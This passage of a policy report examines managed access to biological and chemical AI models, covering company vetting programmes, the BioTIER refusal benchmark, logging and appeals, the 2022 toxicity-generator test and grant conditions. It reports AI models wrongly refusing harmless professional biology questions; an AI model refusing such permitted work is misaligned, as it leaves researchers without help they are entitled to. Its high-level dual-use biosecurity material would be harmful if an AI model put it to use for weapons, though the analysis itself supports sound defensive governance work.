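The main objection to checking people is that the dangerous user may have excellent credentials. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and points out that no law required the company to act. All five involved scientists, the group that credential checks tend to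 let in, and the evidence came from what they did with the model, though work that could support a weapon doesn't prove that anyone wanted one. Feldman and colleagues concede that careful misuse by an insider would be hard to detect, and that a government could set up a front institution.

Institutions may also be poor judges of their own staff, as with local biosafety committees, because a university that profits from a professor's grants has little incentive to doubt the professor. They have the opposite incentive with outsiders. Under the proposal, an institution that repeatedly vouches for the wrong people can lose access for everyone it employs, so a cautious administrator will turn away a visiting scholar from an unfamiliar country. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a useful sign of risk, but it could as easily mean that the person knows nobody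 there.

The argument also overstates the contrast between people and content, because the second stage of the scheme screens content. The difference is that a person, instead of a filter, decides what happens after a match. That is a real improvement for vaccine researchers, but it takes staff time. Feldman and colleagues accept that none of the scheme works on downloaded weights.

One proposal compares its scheme with the US programme that regulates dangerous pathogens. Under that programme, institutions register, name a responsible official and control access day to day, while the Department of Justice assesses the security risk of each person seeking access. A university hosting a model could divide the work in the same way, but without a law behind the arrangement it would have to control access and assess the risks itself.

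### The companies' vetted access programmes

AI companies now run checks of this kind for their general-purpose and life-science models. OpenAI has widened its programme in stages:

- Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* was open to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. OpenAI weighed their biosafety and security controls and the intended use.
- In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a life-science model, to selected business customers with strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).
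- In May it extended access to vetted developers of biodefence tools and to government partners, as announced in OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.
- In October it offered sponsored access to eligible academic laboratories, in OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

University laboratories became eligible for sponsored access six months after businesses did. The early partners were large organisations. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) lists Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which planned to use the model in work on vaccines against an Ebola outbreak. Established institutions are the easiest to check, so a company starting a programme will naturally begin with them.

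Under the plan in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution proves their position to the company once and can then add the researchers in their laboratory. In August 2026, verified biologists and chemists still had to use Anthropic's Opus models because its Fable models blocked professional biology questions. Anthropic was setting up a separate programme with the US government for its Mythos models, and the first participants had enrolled.

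Both companies combine checks on people with limits on content. OpenAI's special programme gave approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocked anything associated with weapons. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark uses a similar division. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes its 542 questions, written by 15 specialists. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless even when they touch on sensitive subjects.

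SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers on risky and harmless questions. Refusal rates on the risky questions ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and every open-weight model refused fewer than half. Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the worst answered 75%. The wrongly refused questions were mostly on topics close to dangerous ones, and many vaccine researchers work on such topics. After an update, one Google model refused almost 30% more of the risky questions without refusing more of the harmless ones.

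But the benchmark does not test whether models answer verified researchers while refusing the same questions from other users. SecureBio's post describes no trial with verified accounts, and the scoring groups the 149 questions meant for verified researchers with those that models should always refuse. The version a company gives to approved virologists would therefore lose marks for answering questions it is meant to answer. A better test would ask the same 149 questions from an ordinary account and an approved one and report the difference.

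GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found a related gap in the companies' own risk evaluations. These evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version of a model and less consistently covered trusted access programmes, whose users may get a model that refuses less. Evaluating these deployments is one of the report's priorities. An outside review of Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB risk determination*, criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although third parties had examined other risks.

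In the example project, the panel should therefore test the model exactly as approved users will receive it. If staff can switch off a filter in the hosted service for trusted users, the panel needs test results with the filter off.

### What a host can log

A host can record who sent each request, when they sent it, what they asked and what the model returned. Carter and Butchello suggest a second identity check for users who send an unusually large number of requests.

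Flagging requests about high-risk pathogens suits a general-purpose tool, but it is useless for the example laboratory's virus-trained model because every request concerns a dangerous virus. The laboratory has to look for requests that don't match the project the user described. Someone who applied to assess variants found in patients should mostly submit sequences that exist in nature, so thousands of requests about invented ones would justify emailing the user. So would systematic requests that produce enough answers to train a copy of the model.

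The same logs could hurt honest users. They may contain a company's unpublished vaccine design, or show that a laboratory is about to publish. Scientists who fear funding cuts have some reason to hesitate before giving their names, because NIH chose the grants on its 2025 suspension list by subject matter. A table of which researchers asked which questions about a virus's ability to escape immunity would make another such list much easier to compile.

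The grant terms can reduce this risk. The laboratory could store names apart from requests and join the two only when a reviewer opens a case. It could delete routine logs after a year and give the funder totals instead of names. Some participants in the NTI project suggested linking monitoring to law enforcement when warranted. If a laboratory accepts that, it should tell users beforehand what would trigger a report and who decides. Deleting logs makes slow misuse harder to reconstruct, so a funder that worries more about insiders who misuse the model gradually might reasonably want them kept for three years.

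### Withdrawing access

Withdrawing access to a hosted model is technically easy because the host can cancel the user's credentials. Once a user has a copy of the weights, the laboratory can only invoke the licence and ask the user to delete that copy.

Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share a list of people and institutions that have lost access, so that a banned user cannot move to another provider. They leave review deadlines and appeals to each host. This is a serious omission, because with a shared list, one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of a whole field's tools. GISAID's dispute with the Wuhan market researchers is the sort of case that would have spread to other hosts under such a system.

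A fair procedure for the example project could begin with the laboratory withholding the suspicious result and asking the user about it, while the account stays open. If the answer does not satisfy a named member of staff within two working days, the laboratory suspends the account and sends the case to the funder's panel, which hears the user's side and decides within two weeks. Other hosts learn of the suspension only after the panel has upheld it. If a request suggests imminent harm, the laboratory should suspend the account before questioning the user.

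### Staff time for the example project

Carter and Butchello warn that verification at levels 3 and 4 needs continuing resources, but they give no figures. The illustrative estimate below assumes that each year 600 people register for the general model's weights, 120 apply to use the hosted virus-trained model and five ask for its weights. It also assumes that about 100 people use the hosted model at any time and together set off ten monitoring alerts a week.

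| Task | Number a year | Time for each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations that software clears, with spot checks | 540 | 1 minute | 9 |
| Registrations that need a person | 60 | 20 minutes | 20 |
| Straightforward applications for the hosted virus model | 90 | 1 hour | 90 |
| Difficult applications | 30 | 3 hours | 90 |
| Requests for the virus model's weights | 5 | 8 hours | 40 |
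| Yearly renewals | 100 | 15 minutes | 25 |
| Monitoring alerts | 520 | 20 minutes | 173 |
| Full investigations | 6 | 10 hours | 60 |
| **Total** | | | **507** |

If a full-time post is 1,600 hours a year, this work takes up just under a third of one, not counting any spending on computing, software or lawyers. An administrator can't do all of it, because judging whether a request makes sense requires some knowledge of virology. Registration for the general model takes 29 hours, which supports the view of the interviewees who thought a simple form was little trouble.

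The number of alerts is the least certain entry. If applications for the hosted virus model doubled, the total would rise to 687 hours. If a badly tuned monitor produced 30 alerts a week instead of ten, the total would rise to 854 hours, more than half of a full-time post, and staff would start closing alerts unread. A laboratory should therefore set its alert threshold according to how many alerts it can investigate properly, and tell the funder that number.

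A shared platform would reduce the work of checking users, since one team could check a virologist once for ten models. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could also use existing ties, such as a common funder or research collaboration, to confirm that a user is legitimate. A public funder already knows its grant holders and could clear them almost automatically. That would save many hours, which staff could spend on unfamiliar applicants if the funder didn't cut their jobs.

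Yearly totals also don't show how many applications could arrive in a single week. If the virus started an outbreak and 50 laboratories applied at once, even straightforward checks would take 50 hours, and the grant terms entitle vaccine researchers to predictions within days. The laboratory can avoid most of this delay by checking vaccine and public-health groups in advance, including some in countries where the virus circulates, and keeping their accounts inactive until they need them.

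## Applying the rules to chemical models

Chemists at the example university are building a model that predicts whether a small molecule will be toxic, and they need to know whether the genome laboratory's rules suit it. Those rules mainly protect scarce data. Much of the useful data in chemistry is already public, but governments have controlled the materials for decades.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

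The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bars its 193 member countries from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons. Its three schedules list the chemicals that get the closest checks. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, and Schedule 3 covers ones that industry makes in bulk.

The Convention bans more than the chemicals on its lists. Under the general-purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and has a type and amount that fit that purpose. The Convention uses this definition to decide what is forbidden and the lists to decide what inspectors look at most closely, whereas the US pathogen policies kept switching between a list and a definition.

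In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin that appears on none of the treaty's schedules. Fernando Arias, who then headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's international body, replied in his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity counts as a chemical weapon, whether the chemical came from a living thing or a laboratory. The same reasoning would cover the use of a molecule that a model had only just proposed.

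OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and check what governments declare. In July 2023 they verified that countries had destroyed all declared stockpiles of chemical weapons (OPCW, 2024). The ban on biological weapons has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

Inspection works less well when a government lies. The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by 2014, yet Bashar al-Assad's forces went on using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). In March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems OPCW staff had identified in Syria's declarations remained unresolved. Money is also short. Koblentz reports that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, and the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of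 the OPCW* (2026) supports restoring 241 industry inspections. The inspectors concentrate on governments and industrial plants, so they would be unlikely to notice one person working in a rented room.

Export controls cover some of that gap. The Australia Group, an informal group of more than 40 governments formed in 1985, agrees on lists of precursors and equipment that exporters need a licence to ship. These controls suit chemistry because a chemical does not reproduce, so a would-be attacker who wants to do more harm has to buy more material, in amounts that suppliers and customs officers can notice.

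### No committee for chemists

Chemistry has no equivalent of dual-use research review. A university's chemical safety staff worry mainly about fires, spills and exposure. The July 2026 US policy covers toxins of biological origin but not synthetic chemicals, so a chemist who designs toxic molecules on a computer does not have to tell anyone.

Chemists rely on voluntary codes, including the Hague Ethical Guidelines and the Global Chemists' Code of Ethics. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of its scientific advisers, cites research finding that codes work best when scientists, policymakers and security specialists keep talking to one another. A code can make a chemist think about misuse, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

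### The 2022 drug-discovery test

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, develops software for finding new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited it to speak about how such software could be misused. Its researchers later wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

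To prepare, the researchers tested whether their own molecule generator could serve a harmful purpose. Within hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software rated some new ones as even more toxic. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Fabio Urbina, who worked on the test, said the output looked much like the company's ordinary work. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, told WRAL TechWire that such data had been easy to get "from public sources with off-the-shelf technology".

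The researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. Every toxicity figure was a prediction, and such predictions tend to be least reliable for molecules unlike those in the training data. The test also did not show that anyone could make the new molecules, keep them stable or deliver them. The known weapons in the output suggest that the software was searching in the right region, but a wrongdoer would have learned nothing new from them.

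In *A different shade of grey* (2022), the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical weapons. The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway gives this some support. The Aum Shinrikyo cult had money and trained chemists, and it used a nerve agent known since the 1930s. The attack killed at least 13 people, far fewer than the cult had intended, but not because it lacked a better design.

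A new molecule could still pose a risk without being deadlier than existing ones. The Convention would forbid its use as a weapon, but the practical controls depend on lists, and officials cannot list a chemical they do not know about. The test is therefore better evidence that the lists need supplementing than that AI has made chemical weapons much easier to use.

### Disclosure and the proposed access rules

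The company presented its findings at the conference in 2021 and published a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following March. The company's co-authors worked at King's College London and Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory (Hendrix, 2022, *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*). They described the result but did not publish the list of molecules.

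Unlike the team that tested DNA-screening software, the chemists had nobody to warn before publishing, because the weakness lay in ordinary tools that drug developers everywhere already used. Publication may have given a few people the idea of misusing these tools, but it also alerted a field that had barely considered the problem, and nobody has measured either effect.

The commentary proposed several changes, which King's College London summarises:

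- developers should offer models to the public through an API and supply code and data on request;
- authorities should have a hotline for reports of lapses, or of people developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes;
- funders and review boards should ask applicants for broader impact statements;
- universities should train students in the ethics of misuse, especially those in computing.

The first proposal is a simple form of managed access, but the phrase "on request" weakens it, since a developer who sends the code and data to everyone who asks has released the model after a short delay. The impact statement is easier to adopt and would have applied to this company, even though the company is private, because NIH grants helped pay for its machine-learning software. Ekins (2024), in *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Chemical Security*, put the company's total at more than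 20 grants worth about $21.2 million since 2016.

The researchers also pointed out that many companies will make a chemical to order, with few if any checks against new, extremely toxic ones. DNA suppliers at least have a tradition of screening orders to build on.

### What the OPCW's advisers recommended

OPCW's work on AI grew quickly after 2024. In April of that year, it met experts from companies including IBM and Google DeepMind, according to AiXist (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk. OPCW (2025) reported that an October conference in Morocco drew 190 participants from 46 member countries and stressed that every region should share in AI's benefits. At the members' annual conference in November 2025, the Republic of Korea's *Agenda Item 21* (2025) noted the "dual nature of AI", which can help both peaceful chemistry and misuse.

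The main product is the advisers' report, which fifteen experts from science and industry worked on throughout 2025 and published in March 2026. At that point, the full advisory board still had to formally adopt it and the director-general still had to endorse it. Half of its 16 recommendations concern OPCW's own work, such as processing declarations, training inspectors and identifying unknown substances.

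Three others bear directly on access to models. The advisers want OPCW to:

- keep a current list of companies that sell AI tools for planning how to make chemicals, paying special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check;
- work with AI developers, chemists and journals so that they know about the Convention;
- draw up a list of signs of misuse that national authorities can recognise, such as requests about scheduled chemicals with no legitimate reason.

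The advisers also suggest that vendors check users' identities, screen requests and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. They took the idea of testing from Pannu and colleagues' work on biological models, which pose a different problem. The advisers do not recommend that governments restrict any model. OPCW can raise awareness among vendors, but vendors may ignore it.

The advisers' most useful observation for a funder is that monitoring precursor purchases gives "only a partial picture". Some laboratories now let customers send instructions over the internet and have machines do the chemistry, so a customer who combines such a service with an AI design tool may never buy a precursor or touch any equipment. The advisers expect controls on logins, records and submitted jobs to matter more as these laboratories spread. The laboratories' own staff would be best placed to notice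 a strange request.

### Which parts of the tiers still help

The NTI levels are for biological tools, so a funder has to adjust them for chemistry. Many chemical design models are small enough for a student to train on a single workstation. The ReproBAIT study tested coding agents on three targets, including a closed molecular design tool, and its results give reason to doubt that keeping code secret protects much.

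The data are also harder to restrict. The advisers cite a 2018 model that used safety data on 190,000 chemicals. Its balanced accuracy averaged 87% across nine kinds of toxicity test, while repeated animal tests agreed with one another 81% of the time. The nine kinds include tests for mild hazards such as skin irritation, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the model would rank extremely toxic chemicals. But the model shows how much ordinary toxicity data researchers can already use.

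Filtering the training data of toxicity models would do harm, because these models have to learn from toxic chemicals. If developers removed the most toxic ones, a model might predict that a drug company's dangerous candidate was safe.

| Part of the rules | Value for chemical models |
|---|---|
| Rating before release | Useful, because it finds the few projects that need more than a form |
| Outside review | Useful for those few, if the panel includes a toxicologist and a chemist who makes molecules |
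| Holding back a release | Rarely useful, since others could build a similar model within weeks |
| Withholding weights | Useful only if the model learned from data that others cannot get |
| Filtering training data | Harmful for toxicity models |
| Restricting datasets | Useful for new, unpublished measurements of highly toxic chemicals |
| Checking users and keeping logs | Most useful where a service can also make the molecule |

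Two of NTI's three aggravating factors, new experimental data and novel designs, are still useful for chemical models. The third, generality, is less informative because many harmless chemical models cover a huge range of molecules. A better third factor is how close the system comes to producing a physical substance.

The National Academies committee expected harm from a designed toxin to stay local, so a funder could reasonably limit stand-alone chemical models to level 3 and reserve level 4 for systems that can also make what they design. Someone worried about repeated attacks, or about a government with factories, might prefer to keep level 4 available for both.

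### The toxicity model

The university's hypothetical model takes a molecule's structure and estimates the chance that the molecule will damage the liver, heart or skin. Drug developers could use the model to drop toxic candidates early, and regulators could use it to reduce animal testing. A public grant funds the model, and the team trains it in a weekend on publicly available safety data.

The funder's screening question about pathogen measurements would not flag this project. Three extra questions on the application form would cover chemistry: whether the project uses unpublished measurements of highly toxic chemicals, whether the model will propose new molecules, and whether anyone will connect the model to equipment that makes them.

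The answer to all three questions is no for the basic model. It matches a misuse scenario fairly closely, because its only purpose is to predict toxicity, but it adds almost nothing to what anyone can already build. The team confirms this by comparing it with a free model, rates it level 1, and posts the code, data and weights, since hosting it instead would not prevent misuse.

Open release may also help companies that make chemicals to order, which could use the model to screen requests, though it would raise many false alarms. Suppose a company receives 100,000 orders a year, ten of them dangerous, and the model classifies 87% of both the harmless and the dangerous orders correctly. It would catch about nine of the ten but also flag about 13,000 harmless orders, nearly 1,500 for each dangerous one it caught. The company would have to look only at the most extreme predictions and combine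 them with checks on the customer. It should also keep its thresholds private, since the advisers warn that people could design molecules to deceive AI detection systems.

In the second year, a government defence laboratory offers the team unpublished measurements of several hundred highly toxic chemicals. The team first has to decide whether the model needs them. Most drug candidates are very different from these chemicals, so the measurements may hardly improve the predictions that drug developers want, and declining them is the easiest safeguard.

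If the team has a good reason to use the measurements, such as helping hospitals treat poisoning by an unfamiliar chemical, it should train a separate version on them and rate that version level 3. The measurements and the weights stay on the university's computers. Identified users with a reason get hosted access, and poison centres and emergency services get their accounts before an accident happens. The public version stays public because it was not trained on the measurements.

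The bigger change comes when the chemistry department buys an automated laboratory. The team wants to add a generator that proposes new molecules and have the machines make the best ones overnight, including for users at other universities. The combined system is level 4, although each component might be level 1 or 2 by itself. Purchase records would show a respectable university buying ordinary supplies, with no information about the outside user who chose the molecule.

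The safeguards should therefore apply to the laboratory. Software should compare each proposed compound with the schedules and with the toxicity model's predictions. A named chemist should then approve every new compound before the machines start, since a schedule check alone would miss anything new. The laboratory should verify outside users and keep a record of each job. Approval would slow the overnight runs, but the chemist could clear a whole batch in the afternoon. Every country in the Convention has a national authority that deals with the OPCW, and the department should identify a contact there before outside users get access.

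## Writing access rules into public funding

In the example project, the university promises to rate two genome models, wait for a panel, guard a set of virus measurements and check the people who use them. No US law requires any of this for a computer model, but a funder can make the promises binding by writing them into the award. The funder has the most influence before it signs, when it can still refuse to fund the project. After that, its main threat is to stop paying, which has little force once it has made the last payment.

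### What a government funder may restrict

In September 1985, three years after a National Academies committee's report in favour of open science, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not proprietary research or industrial development. If national security requires control, the funding agency should classify the work. If the work is not classified, the agency may restrict how federally funded researchers conduct or report it only if a statute allows it. The Bush administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, weeks after the anthrax attacks.

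Few university laboratories can do classified work, because staff need security clearances and most foreign students would have to leave the project. The 2012 policy on dual-use research of concern followed the same logic as the directive. If an agency could not reduce a project's risks in other ways, it could ask the researchers to redact their paper voluntarily, classify the work, or withhold funding.

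NSDD-189 binds federal agencies but not private charities, and a later president could withdraw it. In 1985, nobody had reason to ask whether a trained model is a "product" of research, like a paper, or a piece of equipment. If "product" is read broadly enough to include models, a federal grant condition that forbids posting weights conflicts with the directive unless a statute supports it. The July 2026 policy already goes some way toward such restrictions for risky experiments. Under it, laboratories may have to limit technology transfer and manage "information sharing", and the government expects authors to tell journals about any such measures that were a condition of funding.

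A federal funder can reduce the conflict by letting the laboratory publish its findings and limiting access only to the weights and the measurements. The applicant can propose those limits in an access plan, which the funder accepts as part of the award.

Export controls add compliance work to such a plan. US export regulations exempt technology and software that its makers have published, or that comes from fundamental research they intend to publish. The exemption lasts only while the researchers are free to publish. A laboratory that agrees to keep its weights private probably loses the exemption for them, and its university would then have to check them against the control lists. Most university research needs no licence for most countries, but some technology connected with listed pathogens does. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student inside the United States also counts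 as an export to the student's country.

An international funder of vaccine research that already manages access told Carter and Butchello that it expected export rules to make some of its databases and models hard to share with partners abroad. The example university should therefore ask its export-control office to classify the virus measurements before a foreign researcher joins the team, since several people may already have seen them by the time they are released.

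The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits US government funders. In 1991 a federal trial court struck down a clause in an NIH contract for research on an artificial heart device that would have required Stanford University to get approval before publishing preliminary findings. Other courts need not follow that ruling. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may choose which activities its money supports but may not use a grant to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. A condition on two named models is therefore legally safer than one on everything the laboratory writes about the virus. An appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Whether it protects model weights is less clear, because people can run weights but cannot read them in the ordinary sense.

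A private charity does not face these constitutional limits and can write stricter terms. But it can enforce those terms only through contract law and the prospect of future grants.

### Two conditions on federal money

The US government backed its July 2026 research policy with the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government. Every federal life-science award should soon include a statement that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. Under the Act, the government can recover three times its losses, plus fines, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. Insiders can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A violation by one researcher may count as a violation by the whole institution. A laboratory can lose its funding even for failing to recognise and report that its work has unexpectedly become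 dangerous.

*New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises institutions to document the scientific basis for each classification. It adds that the reach of the False Claims Act will depend on the wording of individual awards. The penalties are heavy enough to make universities careful, but a careful university may avoid any work that looks doubtful. The penalties do nothing about model release, which the policy mostly leaves out.

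The DNA screening rule requires less of scientists, who mainly have to buy from a supplier that screens its orders. The federal government had already made this a condition of life-science grants in 2024, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but that version relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied. CITI Program explains that under the November 2026 replacement, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. The rule also covers benchtop machines that make DNA in the laboratory. It takes full effect in October 2027, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes penalties much like those in the July policy.

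| | July 2026 research policy | November 2026 DNA screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of grant holders | Judge correctly whether work is dangerous, and report changes | Buy DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers |
| Who checks | The institution, the funding agency and an independent review body | NIST tests the screening systems; the health department lists suppliers |
| Penalties | False Claims Act liability, loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion | The same |
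| Privately funded work | Institutions with federal life-science money must report risky projects every year | No duty, though suppliers may choose to screen every customer |

The purchasing rule is easier to enforce because an auditor can check invoices against a list, whereas checking a scientist's judgement about risk requires another scientist.

Both policies depend on federal money, so they have trouble reaching privately funded work. Under the July policy, a university that receives any federal life-science funding must look for dangerous projects on its premises, whoever pays for them, and report them each year to its main federal funder. Baer considers this institution-wide reach one of the policy's most consequential features. If a company paid an American university to repeat the horsepox experiment, the government would probably hear about it, but the policy would not forbid the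 work. An institution without federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and warned that failing to do so may affect its future eligibility. The US government concedes in a footnote that stopping dangerous work by every US organisation would require a new statute.

The DNA rule could also affect private customers, because a supplier that sells to both them and federal grantees may find it simpler to screen everyone. NTI notes, however, that nothing requires this and that firms with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes that suppliers will screen all their customers. Gigi Gronvall objected that the rule covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, whose makers are encouraged but not required to offer trade-ins. Drew Endy of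 Stanford University doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new work.

Foreign suppliers that want to sell to American grant holders also have a reason to comply. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that such market-access rules could spread screening internationally without a treaty, and describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Others want a law. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one that covers every supplier.

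A developer can post model weights from any computer, so models have no equivalent of the DNA supplier. The closest thing is a shared hosting platform. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer cheap or free computing to developers who manage access properly. If a public funder also opened such a platform to companies and charities, some would accept its rules in return for the computing. A developer with enough money could still ignore the offer.

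### How public and charitable funders handle models

Two of NTI's case studies concern unnamed US national laboratories. One holds datasets, design software and generative models for biodefence. It has published some of these and will share its design models with vetted academic and company partners. Its most sensitive systems feed laboratory results back into the models, and outsiders can use these systems only in person and under supervision. Funders generally decide which partners need vetting, and the laboratory vets them. It consulted biosecurity experts about the risks but found no established method for assessing them.

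The other laboratory built the epidemic model that only federal agencies may use. Its government sponsor clearly told the team to restrict access, and the team thought the decision would have been much harder without that instruction. Neither laboratory had trouble finding money, computers or legal help, so their experience is a poor guide to what a university can manage, but it shows how much a clear instruction from the funder helps.

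The US Genesis Mission gives national laboratories a larger role. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 directed the Department of Energy, which oversees those laboratories, to build a shared platform of scientific data, AI models, computing and automated laboratories. The department must vet its users, set uniform, strict rules for outsiders' use of its data and models, and comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. The order has no scale of misuse risk like NTI's. Unless the department adds one, it might check a botanist using a crop model as strictly as a virologist, or check the virologist too lightly.

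The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccine development, is planning access rules for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine before the system exists. The Engine would use AI agents to help with vaccine work from virus surveillance to regulatory paperwork, aiming to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users will face stricter checks for riskier tools and data. These tiers will also protect patient records, human genomes and companies' unpublished designs. Users who need the full system will sign contracts with CEPI and its partners, and CEPI has asked RAND to identify ways someone could misuse the system.

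Combining these purposes saves effort, since one contract can cover both privacy and biosecurity. But it also makes refusals harder to interpret, because applicants may not know whether they were refused over a safety concern or a company's commercial interest. Participants at a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee decisions about who counts as trusted, and wanted those decisions to reflect local circumstances. CEPI intends to write objective criteria in advance. Technical work on the engine has only begun, so there is no record yet of how many people it admits or how quickly.

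European and British funders have general rules on misuse but few aimed at AI models. Since 2005, Britain's main public funders of biology, along with the charity Wellcome, have asked applicants to consider whether their research could be misused. This practice applies to models in principle, but it was designed for experiments. No British law set such rules for models, at least as of mid-2025. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) found that the government had not yet delivered its promised law on advanced AI development, and they proposed specific defences against the risks of biological design tools.

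The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, screens proposals for security problems and asks for data that are "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A grant holder can therefore keep virus measurements private by giving reasons.

The EU's AI Act exempts models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. A university could lose the first exemption if it offered its genome model to drug companies for commercial use, but it might still face few duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines mainly treat models that produce language, images or video as "general-purpose", and the Act places its heaviest obligations for models on that class. European funders who want access rules for biological models will probably have to write them into grants, as American funders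 do.

### Who pays, and what researchers gain

In NTI's case studies, the smaller organisations worried about cloud-computing bills, legal fees and the staff time needed to verify each user. A foundation that shares biological datasets found that one standard licence did not suit all its contributors, and working out an alternative took considerable time and money. A well-drafted set of standard licences could save hundreds of laboratories the same legal fees. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for such licences, as well as shared platforms and tools for checking users.

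Career incentives push researchers towards open release. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees, reports that it took years to persuade them to value open-source software. It predicts that most committees would not give similar credit for a model under managed access. This is one person's experience, but it fits how the field works, since a public model brings downloads and citations while a restricted one mostly brings administrative work. Funders cannot rewrite universities' promotion criteria, but they can count a well-run hosted model as a research output in their own grant competitions and send its developer a yearly letter reporting how many people used it.

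Open-code rules also encourage full release, and several of NTI's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold. A funder should first check whether its own rules conflict with access limits. NIH, for instance, has required data-sharing plans since 2023 but lets applicants give legal, ethical or technical reasons for limiting what they share. If funders listed biosecurity as an accepted reason, laboratories would not each have to argue for it.

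The July policy's lists of foreign institutions and individuals of concern are unlikely to reassure foreign scientists who already distrust a platform run by the US government. The example university can help by hosting the model itself and sending the federal funder only totals. It could also let a partner institution abroad run a second copy, but the panel would have to check that institution's security, and the copy might need an export licence.

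### Conditions for the example project

In plain words, the award could contain these terms:

1. These conditions apply to the two genome models and the virus measurements that this award supports. The laboratory may publish its findings and do other research without the funder's permission.
2. The university will rate both models before training and before release. It will tell the funder before anyone trains either model on new pathogen measurements.
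3. The funder's panel will decide how the university may release the virus-trained model within 90 days of receiving the test results. It may extend that period once, with written reasons.
4. Registered users may download the general model. Approved users may send requests to the virus-trained model, but its weights stay in the university's secure environment unless the panel approves an exception.
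5. The virus measurements stay in the same environment. If this virus or a close relative causes an outbreak, an official named in the award can give identified researchers access within a day.
6. The university will delete routine user logs after a year and will send the funder totals without names.
7. The funder will pay for hosting and user checks for five years after release, under a separate agreement. If payments stop, the university may close the service after six months' notice and pass the weights to an agreed custodian.
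8. The university may appeal against a rating, and a scientist may appeal against a refusal of access. Three outsiders, whom the funder and university choose together at the start, will decide within 30 days. Restricted material stays private meanwhile.
9. The panel will review all restrictions on 1 October each year, beginning in the year after release. If it misses the date by more than 60 days, registration for the general model ends. Restrictions on the virus-trained model continue, and the funder must publish the reason for the delay.
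10. The university will report any breach within three working days. An honest mistake that it reports promptly will not cost it funding. If the laboratory hides a breach, the funder may end the award and refuse it new grants for up to three years.

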